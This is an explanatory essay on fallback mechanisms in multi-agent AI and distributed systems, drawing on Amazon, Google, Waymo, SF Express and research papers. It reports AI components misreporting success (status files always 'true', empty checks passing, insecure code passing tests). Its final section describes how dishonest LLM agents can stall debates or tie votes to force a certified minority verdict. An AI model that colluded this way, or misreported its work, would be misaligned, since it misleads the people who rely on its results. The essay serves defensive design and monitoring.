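Suppose the main method gives no answer in one case out of 100, and the backup gives none in one case out of ten. If the two failures are unrelated, only one case in 1,000 ends without an answer, so even a mediocre backup reduces the number of unanswered cases by a factor of ten.

A worse answer is often much better than none. AWS advises online shops to show the rest of the page instead of an error message when their recommendation service breaks. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's reliability handbook, suggests that an overloaded search service could search only part of its data, or rank the results with a faster and less accurate method.

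Answers that take less computation can also keep an overload from spreading through the service, which is worth slightly worse search results. When an overloaded server crashes, its work moves to the other servers, which may then crash too. In Google's example, a service runs well at 10,000 requests per second and starts to collapse at 11,000. Lowering the traffic to 9,000 doesn't save it, because too few servers are still healthy. If only a tenth are healthy, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 before the service can recover.

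A simple rule has fewer ways to fail, and AWS wants the backup path to be much simpler than the main one. A majority vote easily meets that standard. The main path in the Hierarchical Adaptive Consensus Network needs a debate, similarity scores and three checks, while a vote only requires counting proposals.

Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for many websites, added fallbacks because of an outage that lasted about two hours and ten minutes in November 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025). A faulty update to a machine-learning model that detects bots triggered the outage. Cloudflare's systems now keep the last configuration that worked, where possible. For cases where they can't, engineers have decided in advance whether each product should let traffic through with reduced functions or block it. The last working configuration is an unusually safe fallback because it has already run under real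 conditions.

### Whether the system can stop

The case for a fallback is strongest when a system has to keep acting, as a plane's flight computers do, and weaker when it can stop safely, as the Swedish railway can.

Most systems that write patches can return nothing without doing much harm, because the bug stays open and a developer looks at it later. Waiting does more harm if the bug has brought down a live service. The risk of stopping can also change during a task. A company can postpone moving its database while its agents disagree about the plan, but once half the data has moved, stopping may be worse than following either plan.

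AWS treats this as partly a business decision. A payment system may need to keep its records consistent even if it has to refuse some payments, while a real-time application may need to stay available even if some of its data is out of date. Shit and Subudhi's design always produces a decision, so it suits the real-time application better than the payment system.

### Gabrielson's case against fallback

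Jacob Gabrielson, a senior engineer at AWS, explains in *Avoiding Fallback in Distributed Systems* (2019) why Amazon almost never uses fallbacks. The article distinguishes a *fallback*, which uses a different mechanism to get the same result, from a *retry*, which repeats the step that failed, and a *failover*, which runs the same step on another copy of the system. Rerunning a crashed test is therefore a retry, while voting because the test crashed is a fallback.

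Gabrielson starts with a program on one computer that requests memory through a function called malloc. If the request fails, the program could try a second function, malloc2, which might use slower disk storage. But malloc usually fails because the computer has run out of memory. Using malloc2 at that point would slow the program down and compete with other programs for the disk.

The backup is also hard to test. An engineer can fake a failed request, but recreating the memory shortage that would surround a real one is much harder. Years may pass before a customer's computer runs malloc2, and by then the engineers who wrote it may have forgotten how it works. Gabrielson thinks it is reasonable to let most programs on a single machine crash when they run out of memory.

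Customers expect more from an online service, but a fallback there can do more damage. Gabrielson's main example is an Amazon outage from around 2001:

1. Amazon's website began to show current shipping speeds next to its products. The data was in a supply-chain database that could not keep up with the website's requests, since some pages listed 25 or more products.
2. Engineers gave each web server a cache, a separate program that stored the data nearby.
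3. They also wrote a fallback. If a server's cache failed, the server would query the database directly. This worked for months.
4. Then all the caches failed at about the same time. Every web server queried the database, and the database locked up.
5. The web servers were all stuck waiting for the database, so no page on the site would load.
6. Amazon's warehouses depended on the same database, so they stopped too, all over the world, until engineers fixed the problem.

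Without the fallback, customers would have lost only the shipping speeds. A test that switched off one cache would not have exposed the danger, because one server's queries were harmless. The fallback also sent traffic back to the database, although Amazon had added the caches because the database could not handle that traffic.

Google had a similar experience during a YouTube outage in 2016, when engineers tried a risky load-shedding procedure that set off a cascading failure. In *Lessons Learned from Two Decades of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues conclude that an outage is a terrible time to try such a procedure for the first time. They still recommend degraded modes if engineers build them deliberately and carefully.

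Some protective features can keep a system down after the original problem has gone. Brooker's *Metastability and Distributed Systems* gives retries as an example. They reduce errors on an ordinary day, which makes the system look healthier, but during an outage they add traffic to a service that is already failing. Google's handbook describes a service that can handle 10,000 requests per second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which come back as retries a second later on top of the new requests. It then rejects 200, then 300, and the excess keeps growing.

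These examples show that a fallback can make an outage much worse, but they don't show how often this happens, because engineers write long reports about backups that brought down a website and seldom write about backups that worked. Gabrielson's conclusion is based on Amazon's experience with large services that share databases and networks, so it is less certain for a program that takes a majority vote among five patches.

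### What Amazon does instead

Gabrielson first recommends improving the main path instead of adding a fallback. For example, a team considering a second database as a fallback could move to a more reliable database. Another option is to return an error and let the program that made the request handle it, such as by trying again.

A service can also get what it needs in advance. Programs on Amazon's rented servers need temporary credentials, which Amazon sends to every server ahead of time. These stay valid for many hours, so the programs can keep using them if the delivery system breaks.

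If a second method is necessary, Gabrielson wants it to run all the time. A service could get an answer from both methods on every request and choose between them at random. A fault in either would then show up during normal operation, and Gabrielson would no longer call the second method a fallback. Google's handbook gives milder advice, which is to keep a few servers close to overload so that the degraded mode gets regular use. It also recommends having a quick way to switch off a complicated degraded mode, because it can start when it shouldn't.

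A system that chooses between patches could improve its main path by writing another test. Jain and colleagues found that extra test-writing runs increased the share of problems solved more than extra patches did. Weighting every agent's vote by a judge's ranking is close to using both the judge and the vote all the time. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, the weighted vote beat both the plain vote and the judge's first choice, and it left no rarely used path to maintain.

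### Which objections apply to a vote

A plain vote avoids the problem that brought down Amazon's website. The candidate solutions already exist, so counting them needs no database, no network connection and almost no computing power. If an overloaded judge model stops replying, switching to a vote reduces the judge's load because the system stops sending it requests.

This advantage disappears if the "vote" is a call to a language model, as in InfCode-C++ and Augment's system. If the judge and the vote-counting model come from the same provider, one outage can disable both. A system that responds to a tie by generating more candidates also adds work, possibly when its models are already overloaded.

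A vote is also easier to test than malloc2, because developers can save the candidates from past cases and count them again whenever they change the code. They still have to run these tests, since a vote can contain the kind of hidden defect that Gabrielson describes. For example, the vote-counting error in the Hierarchical Adaptive Consensus Network's pseudocode has no effect unless two clusters back the same plan.

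Gabrielson's point about running in bad conditions is harder to answer. Malloc2 runs when a computer is short of memory, and similarly, a fallback vote often runs when the problem provides too little information. A vague bug report that led to a useless test may also have led all the agents to make the same mistake. The vote reuses the agents' work, so it needs no new dependency, but any errors in that work carry over.

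The worked example of five agents shows the effect on the results. The assessment could not decide in 25% of cases and was right in 95% of the rest. The vote was right in 50.6% of the cases that reached it, and in 78.9% of all cases. The table compares voting with returning no answer, both when the assessment works normally and when it does not work at all.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
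|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment works, no fallback | 71.25% | 3.75% | 25% |
| Assessment works, vote on the rest | 83.9% | 16.1% | 0% |
| Assessment down, no fallback | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Assessment down, vote on everything | 78.9% | 21.1% | 0% |

In normal operation, the vote raises the rate of right answers by 12.65 percentage points and the rate of wrong answers by 12.35. The system now always answers, but it is wrong more than four times as often as it is without the vote. Whether that makes it more reliable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. For a repair system whose patches go straight into use, the vote probably makes things worse.

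The vote is right much more often when the assessment is down, because the system then votes on easy cases as well as hard ones. Almost four in five of its answers are right. So a vote is a better replacement for a crashed test server than for tests that ran properly and found no winner. The numbers are invented, but the difference will appear whenever the assessment tends to find no winner in cases that are also hard for the agents.

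Developers could check whether the vote helps by using problems with known answers and measuring how often the vote is right when the assessment fails to pick a winner. Published results often omit this measurement. Xia and colleagues report how many bugs Agentless fixed with each combination of tests and voting, but not how often the vote was right when several different patches survived the tests. A team that adopted Agentless or the Hierarchical Adaptive Consensus Network would have to test whether the vote helps on its own cases.

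### When many fallbacks trigger at once

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its driverless taxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes first asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it was starting to deploy the cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

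They also worked for the first few hours of this one. In a filing to a state regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that some lights were out by noon but requests did not rise far above normal until about 5 p.m. The remote workers then took longer to reply. Some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer, which added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, so the main method mostly worked, but too many cars needed help at once. Suppose 20 workers can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. If 30 requests arrive each minute, few cars wait for long, but if 60 arrive, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next to join will wait five minutes. These numbers are illustrative because Waymo declined to tell city officials how many cars it has for each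 remote worker, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car being unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo points out that some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

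The remaining stops still caused serious problems. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. The city doesn't explain why the car that delayed the ambulance had stopped, so a confirmation request may not have been the cause.

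Stopping to ask for help seems safe for a single car, but it is much less safe if hundreds of cars do it on the same evening. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety, who blamed an apparent "operational management failure" in handling the surge in requests. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so its cars have more information and send fewer requests.

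The fallbacks for Amazon's caches and Waymo's cars worked when a few machines needed them but failed when one event made many machines need them together. After a large outage in October 2025, AWS said it would cap the capacity that a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, can remove when failed health checks make it switch traffic to another location (quoted in InfoQ, 2025).

Counting votes takes almost no time, so a vote among AI agents would not create a queue like Waymo's. If an update broke the judge model's output format, thousands of cases could go to a vote within an hour without causing a delay. The jams in San Francisco made the problem obvious, but a sudden rise in votes might go unnoticed unless someone monitored the fallback rate.

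### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will require high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, but it doesn't prescribe a fallback. The text in the European Commission's *Article 15* lists redundancy, such as a backup or a fail-safe plan, as one way that a system "may" achieve this.

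A majority vote could count as a backup plan, but it is a poor match for a fail-safe plan because its purpose is to let the system carry on. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, which reproduces part of the Act's introduction, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when something abnormal happens or when it is working outside set limits.

Other parts of Article 15 could make a weak fallback a legal problem. High-risk systems must be appropriately accurate and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and their instructions must state how accurate they are. A developer who stated a system's average accuracy, but left out that it was right only half the time when it fell back on a vote, might struggle to show that it performed consistently. If a system keeps learning after release, its developer must also limit feedback loops, in which biased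 outputs influence later inputs. This could affect designs like Shit and Subudhi's, which updates its record of each agent's reliability from its own decisions.

None of these requirements applies yet, as of December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates. It came into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Article 15 will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as in hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI that is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterward. However, developers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design doesn't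 change.

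## How can a fallback come to make most decisions unnoticed?

A fallback vote is fast and always returns an answer, so voting more often causes no visible failure. The system's overall accuracy may also barely change. In the two-answer example with five agents, the system was right 83.9% of the time while the assessment worked. If the assessment fails completely, the fallback rate rises from 25% to 100%, but accuracy falls only to 78.9%.

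The average moves so little because two larger changes partly offset each other. The table assumes that when the assessment picks a winner, it is right 95% of the time on both easy and hard cases.

| | Assessment works | Assessment down |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback rate | 25% | 100% |
| Accuracy on easy cases | 95.4% | 99.1% |
| Accuracy on hard cases | 57.0% | 31.7% |
| Accuracy on all cases | 83.9% | 78.9% |

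Without the assessment, results on easy cases improve slightly, because a vote among five agents makes fewer mistakes than the assessment did. Results on hard cases get much worse, but only 30% of cases are hard.

The vote can also take over gradually. If the assessment crashes at random on a third of all cases, the vote makes half of the decisions and accuracy drops by 1.7 points. A developer who checked 100 random decisions a week would probably miss even the full five-point drop, because the measured accuracy typically varies by about four points by chance. The fallback rate gives a much clearer signal. If that rate is normally 25%, the chance that ten cases in a row go to a vote is about one in a million.

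### A trigger that fires too easily

The simplest way for a fallback to make most decisions is for its trigger to treat too many cases as ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different scores, and for 99% of the prompts, at least two answers tied for the top score. A system that fell back on a majority vote whenever the top score was tied would have used the judge's choice for only about 1% of the prompts.

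Some of the answers really were similar, because two of the four came from the same model with the same instructions. But the judge's scores tied on 67% of pairs, compared with only 16% for the reference scores.

The judge could often separate the tied answers when it compared them directly. In a second test, Landesberg found 3,662 pairs on which the judge's scores tied but the reference scores favored one answer. When asked which answer was better, the judge picked a winner for 97.9% of these pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5%. A high fallback rate may therefore be due more to the scoring format than to the candidates.

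Other judges show the same weakness. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) tested a judge on tables that a model had extracted from documents. The judge gave equal scores to 49.1% of non-identical pairs on one dataset and 37.5% on another. Many of these tied pairs differed clearly in quality on a standard measure.

Changes in the inputs can raise the fallback rate further. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports that models comparing the relevance of text passages declared ties in roughly 24% to 45% of cases, and more often when the passages were closer in quality. A repair system that starts to receive subtler bugs may vote more often even though nobody has changed its code.

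### Errors recorded as ties

A program can also count a judge's failure as a tie. *LaoBench* (2025), a test of how well models handle the Lao language, uses a judge to compare answers. If the judge's output is unreadable, the program asks once more, and it records a tie if the second output is unreadable too. That is reasonable in a benchmark, where a tie gives each model half a win. In a system that settles ties by vote, the same rule would send every verdict that stayed unreadable to the vote.

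Sometimes the program misreads the output. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a program that searched each verdict for "CORRECT" before "INCORRECT". Since "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", the program read every "INCORRECT" as "CORRECT". It reported that all of a very small model's initial answers were correct, although the researchers had read transcripts with wrong answers. In a system that chooses between candidate solutions, this bug would turn every rejection into a pass and cause many unnecessary votes. The paper recommends looking for impossible results, such as a count of zero for an outcome that must sometimes occur.

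Empty output is harder to catch when the program accepts a reply because its format is valid. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that judges sometimes return correctly formatted replies with nothing useful in them. The missing score can then produce the same false tie as a missing test result.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) logs unreadable scores by cause and leaves them out of the analysis. For all seven judges in the study, more than half of these failures were scores written in words or replies cut off before the score. A developer could fix both problems, but would have no reason to look for them if the log showed only ties.

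A hidden tie-breaker does little harm if ties are rare. In three datasets of 1,000 items, Kohli found 28 items where the human annotators' top labels were tied. The code had kept whichever label it stored first, an undocumented rule. Switching all 28 labels changed the panel's accuracy by at most 0.7 points.

### A default that left nothing for the language model

At the logistics company SF Express, a hidden fallback decided many more cases. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends whether to approve or reject appeals about liability for damaged parcels. The system applies about nine layers of rules in order. Near the end, a default branch approves any case the earlier rules have not decided. A gate after that branch is meant to send unresolved cases to a language model.

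According to the documentation, the gate handled "<1%" of cases. Zha and colleagues checked the recorded reason for every decision in three test sets, totaling 3,349 cases, and found that the gate had handled none. The documentation described an older version, and someone had since moved the default ahead of the gate, so no case could reach the gate.

This fallback is a default, but a vote could cause the same fault. A vote always produces a winner, so a later check that runs only when there is no winner would never run.

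Zha and colleagues then tested sending the default's cases to the language model, Claude Opus 4.6, instead. In the first run, accuracy on one test set was about the same as before. But every call to the model had failed, because the company's network settings sent the requests through a proxy server that the model's host did not accept. The program approved the case after each error, so the researchers had in effect compared the default with itself. The recorded reasons revealed the failure, showing that 13.5% of cases had gone to the model and that it had answered none of them.

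With the network fixed, activating the gate lowered accuracy on all three test sets.

| Test set | Cases sent to the model | Accuracy with the default | Accuracy with the model | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to develop the rules | 13.3% | 79.6% | 78.6% | −1.0 |
| Held out | 15.6% | 77.3% | 74.4% | −2.9 |
| Most recent week | 19.7% | 76.8% | 72.5% | −4.3 |

The hidden default therefore worked better than the documented design. About three quarters of the appeals deserved approval, and Zha and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the model rejecting too many. That explanation fits the first two sets, but in the most recent week the model added only ten wrongful rejections, while the drop amounts to about 38 extra errors.

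The second column also shows the effect of changing inputs, since the default's share was about 50% higher in the most recent week than in the development set. The default decided every case that the gate was supposed to handle. It did not decide most cases overall on any of the three sets, although the paper says in one place that it handles the majority.

Overall accuracy could have hidden a much worse failure in this system. Approving every appeal in the held-out set would be right 76.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the full program. If all the rules had stopped working and the default had approved everything, accuracy would have fallen by only 0.7 points. Yet the program would have gone from catching 29% of the appeals that deserved rejection to catching none. (Even these accuracy figures may be too high, because the human auditors who set the correct answers could see the program's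 recommendations.)

A default that suits one mix of cases can be wrong for another. On a separate set of 139 cases, the program was right 74.1% of the time, compared with 77.0% for approving everything and 82.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 without any rules. The program's confidence was a poor guide to which decisions were wrong, since it was high for 70% of correct decisions and 64% of incorrect ones.

### How the fallback changes who appears to win

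Even a rarely used fallback can distort a count of who won. In *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems*, Qiu and Gill (2026) built a tutor from four agents. One breaks problems into steps, one corrects misconceptions, one encourages the student, and one prompts them to reflect. The agents propose replies, criticize and revise them, then vote without knowing who wrote which.

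If the vote is tied, they discuss the tied replies and vote again. If the second vote is also tied, a fixed order of roles decides, so voting is the main method and the fixed order is the fallback. Qiu and Gill compared four voting rules, using language models to play the students.

| Voting rule | Fallback rate | Wins: steps | Wins: misconceptions | Wins: encouragement | Wins: reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
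| One vote each | 10% | 61 | 42 | 30 | 89 |
| Ranking | 5% | 77 | 70 | 33 | 43 |
| 25 points each to distribute | 3% | 54 | 42 | 27 | 113 |
| Approve any number | 14% | 69 | 56 | 39 | 70 |

Under approval voting, the agent for steps won 69 turns and the agent for reflection won 70, but up to about 33 of the wins for steps may have come from the fallback instead of from votes. The fallback decided about 33 of the 234 turns, using a fixed order of agents. The agent for steps is first in that order, so it wins every unresolved tie that it is part of. The agent for reflection is last and can't win any of them, so all 70 of its wins came from votes.

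The fallback rates differ partly because some voting rules produce more ties. When four agents each choose whether to approve a reply, it can get only zero to four votes. When each agent has 25 points to distribute, the totals can take many more values. Landesberg's judge had a similar problem because it used so few of the available scores.

Results weren't consistently poor when the fallback rate was high. Approval voting produced the largest improvement on science questions and the smallest on programming problems. Neither result is strong evidence about real tutoring, because the samples were small and the students were simulated, but the fallback rate clearly affects how to interpret the win counts.

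### Who notices

People often discover these failures by reading the system's output. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and used models from eight providers. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while its automated checks showed no problem. The failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks, but a person looking at the output caught roughly 70% of the failures.

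Several of these incidents involved a fallback or a broken check:

- A component could not find a file and switched to a mode without filtering for five days. It wrote a line about this in its log, but nobody read it. The tests passed because they assumed the same wrong file location as the program.
- A weekly review failed to get a reply from its language model, so a simple text filter produced the review from leftover headings. The status file still recorded that the model had worked, because the program wrote "true" there every time.
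- For months, 67 checks passed because they ran no code. The program was looking for their code under the wrong name.

The 70% figure comes from one system with one human operator, and Wu describes the shares as qualitative. The study also included only failures that the automated checks had missed, so it can't show how many problems those checks normally catch. It does show that a log entry offers little protection if nobody reads it.

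Reading the output may work less well for an AI system that writes patches, because a patch chosen by vote looks like any other patch, while a user can tell that a daily summary is shallow. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,030 runs of code-writing agents and confirmed 170 in which the code passed the available functional checks but was insecure. In those cases, agents assigned to review the code did not stop the problem. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, an older model, so current systems may do better.

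### When the vote decides inside a richer method

A system can depend on a vote even if its fallback rate is zero. *Debate or Vote* tested this by separating the two parts of multi-agent debate, the discussion and the vote. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven benchmarks. The paper compared a majority vote on these first answers with votes taken after several kinds of debate lasting two, three or five rounds.

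| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

For both models, a plain vote beat every debate design on average. With Qwen, the vote's whole lead over the best debate came from one arithmetic test, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. With Llama, the vote stayed ahead even without the arithmetic test.

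The paper's mathematical model explains why debate might add so little. Suppose an agent's belief works like an urn with six white balls for the right answer and four black balls for wrong ones. The agent counts five answers, its own and four from agents with the same belief, and adds a matching ball for each. On average it adds three white and two black, giving nine white and six black. The white share stays at 60%, although a particular debate may raise or lower it.

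Real debates can differ from this model, for example if agents find correct arguments more persuasive. Debate did better than voting on some individual tests. When the researchers gave the agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, the best debates scored 84.2% on medical questions, compared with 82.4% for the vote.

Discussion also had a small advantage in Ji and colleagues' experiment on harder medical questions. One agent was right 39.9% of the time, a vote of five 41.1%, and a committee that discussed its answers 42.2%. The committee used more than twice as much text as the vote. In a separate test of discussions among five agents, 90% to 95% of runs stopped after one round because the agents had already agreed. A design that allows many rounds can therefore do little more than count the agents' early opinions.

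This committee kept a popular wrong answer in 73% of the cases where another agent had started with the right one. Pooling the arguments without showing who made them lowered that figure to 60%.

Adding a judge model doesn't necessarily overturn a wrong majority. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined questions on which most agents were wrong but at least one was right. With small models, the judge found the right answer in only 6.7% of these cases on a set of school mathematics problems, but in 72.7% on competition problems.

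Yang and colleagues built a system that finds the step where the agents' reasoning diverges and compares the arguments from there. It raised the two figures to 65.4% and 81.8%. It still falls back on the majority answer in some cases, so a developer who adopted it would need to know how often that happens.

#### The audit of medical systems

In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran six designs for teams of medical agents on 14,400 cases and had a separate model check each stage of the discussion for ten kinds of failure. In 5.11% of the cases, an agent gave the correct answer but the team kept a wrong majority answer. In one example, a radiology agent noticed that the fluid-filled spaces in a patient's brain were enlarged, but two other agents read them as normal and the team accepted the majority's reading.

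This happened in about 4% of the teams' decisions in the first round and 17% to 19% in later rounds. Teams that agree early tend to stop, so later rounds probably contain more of the difficult cases, and the increase is not necessarily due to more discussion.

In 28.76% of cases, the team accepted a claim because the agent that made it had a particular role, such as "radiologist", so counting votes was not the main problem. Agents can also agree for incompatible reasons. In one case, three specialists chose the same answer, which a vote count would record as unanimous, but they used contradictory rules for staging cancer. The final summary described this as a difference in terminology.

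The percentages are approximate, because human experts rejected 48 of the 200 failures they checked and found six failures among 200 cases the model had cleared. The questions came from benchmarks, so the audit doesn't measure how often such errors would harm patients.

### What to log

A useful log records why the system voted, how often it voted, how accurate each route was, and whether the assessment changed the result.

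#### The reason for each vote

The program should record a specific reason for each vote, such as "several candidates passed", "none passed", "the judge timed out" or "the output was unreadable". *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that similarly records which of its checks failed when it returns no answer. The program should also log what actually ran, so that a failed call can't leave a status of "true". Zha and colleagues had to work out how often their system called the language model from the wording of its explanations, because their test program didn't log the calls.

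#### The fallback rate

An alert should fire when the fallback rate rises above or falls below its normal range. A sudden rise may mean that the judge has broken. A rate of exactly zero may mean that the fallback can't run, as with the SF Express gate. Calculating the rate separately for each fallback reason and type of case helps, since a jump from 1% to 10% in unreadable outputs could go unnoticed in a total that varies between 20% and 35%.

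Some researchers already publish these figures. *JuDi* (2026), which presents a method for making language models generate text faster, reports that its fallback decided fewer than 5% of the individual checks on words or parts of words. It also reports almost no difference between results with and without the fallback, which is good evidence that the results came mostly from the main method.

#### Accuracy by route

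Developers should measure accuracy separately for cases that the assessment decided and cases that the vote decided. *VERDICT* (2026) describes a method that checks each step as a model reasons about images and text. If the method rejects all the options, it falls back on choosing one of them. On one benchmark, this fallback ran on 12% of steps, and the system was right on only 47.8% of the questions involved. Its overall score was 59.0%, slightly less than the 60.3% it scored when it rejected nothing, and the separate figures helped its developers explain the difference.

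Estimating an accuracy near 50% to within ten points takes roughly 100 checked cases. At a fallback rate of 5%, a developer would have to check about 2,000 random decisions to include 100 votes, so sampling the votes separately requires less checking. The comparison also has to use the same test cases each time. The accuracy of Zha and colleagues' system at first appeared to fall from 81.1% to 77.3%, but the two figures came from different test sets.

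#### How often the assessment changes the vote's answer

The system can count the votes on every case, including those that the assessment decides, and record whether the vote and the assessment agree. In the two-answer example, if the assessment and the agents err independently within each type of case, the assessment changes the vote's answer in 11.6% of all cases. It corrects a wrong answer in 8.3% of cases and replaces a right answer with a wrong one in 3.3%. The difference between these two figures is the five points of accuracy that the system loses when the assessment fails.

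The share of answers the judge changes can reveal a problem that the fallback rate misses. A judge that reads every case but always picks the most popular answer has a fallback rate of zero, but it contributes nothing because it also changes no answers. A high share isn't always good, because a bad judge may change many correct answers. Developers need cases with known answers to tell whether the changes are improvements.

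#### Making the fallback visible

People who use the result also need some of this information. Zhu and colleagues recommend showing doctors how the votes split and why some agents disagreed. A developer reviewing a patch could likewise see "chosen by three votes to two after both patches passed". OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page describes a similar disclosure for a different fallback. When automated checks flagged a request as possible cybersecurity work, the company could send it to another model, GPT-5.2, and a test version of its coding tool showed the user a notice of the switch.

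Alerts need testing too. Wu's team introduced the fault that each new check was meant to catch, confirmed that the check failed, and then removed the fault. They discovered the 67 empty checks when one of these faults did not set off an alarm. For a system with a fallback vote, developers could switch off the judge in a test copy and see whether anyone gets an alert before the vote has made many decisions.

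## Can someone force or exploit the fallback?

An attacker may be able to send cases to a vote deliberately, as a broken judge can by accident. The attacker has to make the assessment inconclusive and then win the vote, which may be easier than beating the assessment.

A system is only as hard to manipulate as the weakest rule an attacker can make it use, counting the effort needed to trigger that rule. A crude fallback is therefore safe if attackers can't trigger it. Suppose it would take 100 hours of work to get a bad patch past a careful judge model, but only 10 hours to make the judge time out and another 20 to win the fallback vote. The attacker then needs only 30 hours, and making the judge twice as hard to fool wouldn't change that.

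How easily an attacker can force a vote depends on what triggers it. If the system votes when its agents fail to agree, the attacker may not have to do much. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of language-model agents to settle on a number. The groups often failed even when every agent was honest and had no preferred number, and they failed more often when a few agents were dishonest. If the system votes when a time limit passes, one agent may be able to force a vote by stalling, since *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) notes that a dishonest agent can slow down a debate. If the system votes when test scores are tied, the attacker only needs a second patch that passes the same tests.

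### A downgrade attack on internet encryption

In a *downgrade attack*, someone on the network forces two computers to use a weaker mode than they would normally choose (*Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols*). Möller, Duong and Kotowicz (2014) showed in *This POODLE Bites* how to do this to the encryption between web browsers and websites.

By then, a standard called TLS had mostly replaced an obsolete one called SSL 3.0. A browser and a server normally agreed on the newest version that both supported, and this negotiation had protection against tampering. But some old servers couldn't handle it properly, so many browsers responded to a failed connection by trying again with an older version. The attack used those retries:

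1. The attacker interferes with every attempt to connect using TLS.
2. The browser retries with older versions until it reaches SSL 3.0.
3. The attacker uses a flaw in SSL 3.0 to read secret data, such as a cookie that keeps someone logged in. This takes about 256 requests for each byte.

The attack worked even if the browser and the server both supported TLS. Strengthening TLS would not have helped, because the attacker did not need to break it.

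Möller and colleagues recommended turning off SSL 3.0 or, where that wasn't practical, having the browser mark each retry as a fallback. A server that supports a newer version than the one offered can then refuse the connection. *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (Moeller and Langley, 2015) made this a formal standard. Moeller and Langley note that a refusal doesn't prove an attack, because an ordinary network glitch can also cause an unnecessary retry. Engineers later removed the fallback, and *Deprecating TLSv1.0 and TLSv1.1* (Moriarty and Farrell, 2021) prohibits falling back even to the two oldest versions of TLS.

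An AI system could also check whether a fallback is necessary, for example by calling the judge again before counting votes. This would help with timeouts and crashes but not with most ties. A server can detect an unnecessary downgrade by checking which versions it supports. When two patches pass the same tests, the AI system has no comparable way to detect whether an attacker arranged the tie.

### How two agents turned a minority into a winner

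In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues describe an attack of this kind on their own protocol. In their main test, ten agents running on GPT-4o-mini judged 50 climate claims. Each agent said whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient, and gave its reasoning. Eight agents were honest and two were *Byzantine*, meaning they could lie and coordinate with each other.

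The protocol can commit to a verdict along with the agreed reasoning, commit to a bare verdict, or return nothing. It works as follows:

1. It takes the most common verdict. If there is a tie, a published order decides, with "supports" first, "refutes" second and "insufficient" last.
2. It checks for a *quorum*, a minimum number of agents behind the verdict. The quorum is 2*f* + 1, where *f* is the largest number of dishonest agents that the design has to tolerate. Here *f* is two, so the quorum is five, and any five agents include at least three honest ones. Without a quorum, the protocol returns nothing.
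3. A small language model compares the reasoning of the agents behind that verdict. If at least five explanations are similar enough, the protocol commits to the verdict and the reasoning.
4. Otherwise, it falls back on the bare verdict, provided that verdict leads by at least one vote. If it doesn't, the protocol returns nothing.

At least five agents must also sign any decision, which makes it a certified one.

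The flaw was that step 3 didn't check how many votes the winning verdict led by. On one claim, five honest agents answered "insufficient" and three answered "supports". Both dishonest agents answered "supports", which tied the vote at five to five. The protocol used the published order to break the tie in favor of "supports", and the five explanations for that verdict were similar enough to pass. The protocol therefore certified the verdict of the honest minority. The dishonest agents would have needed a third to win the vote outright.

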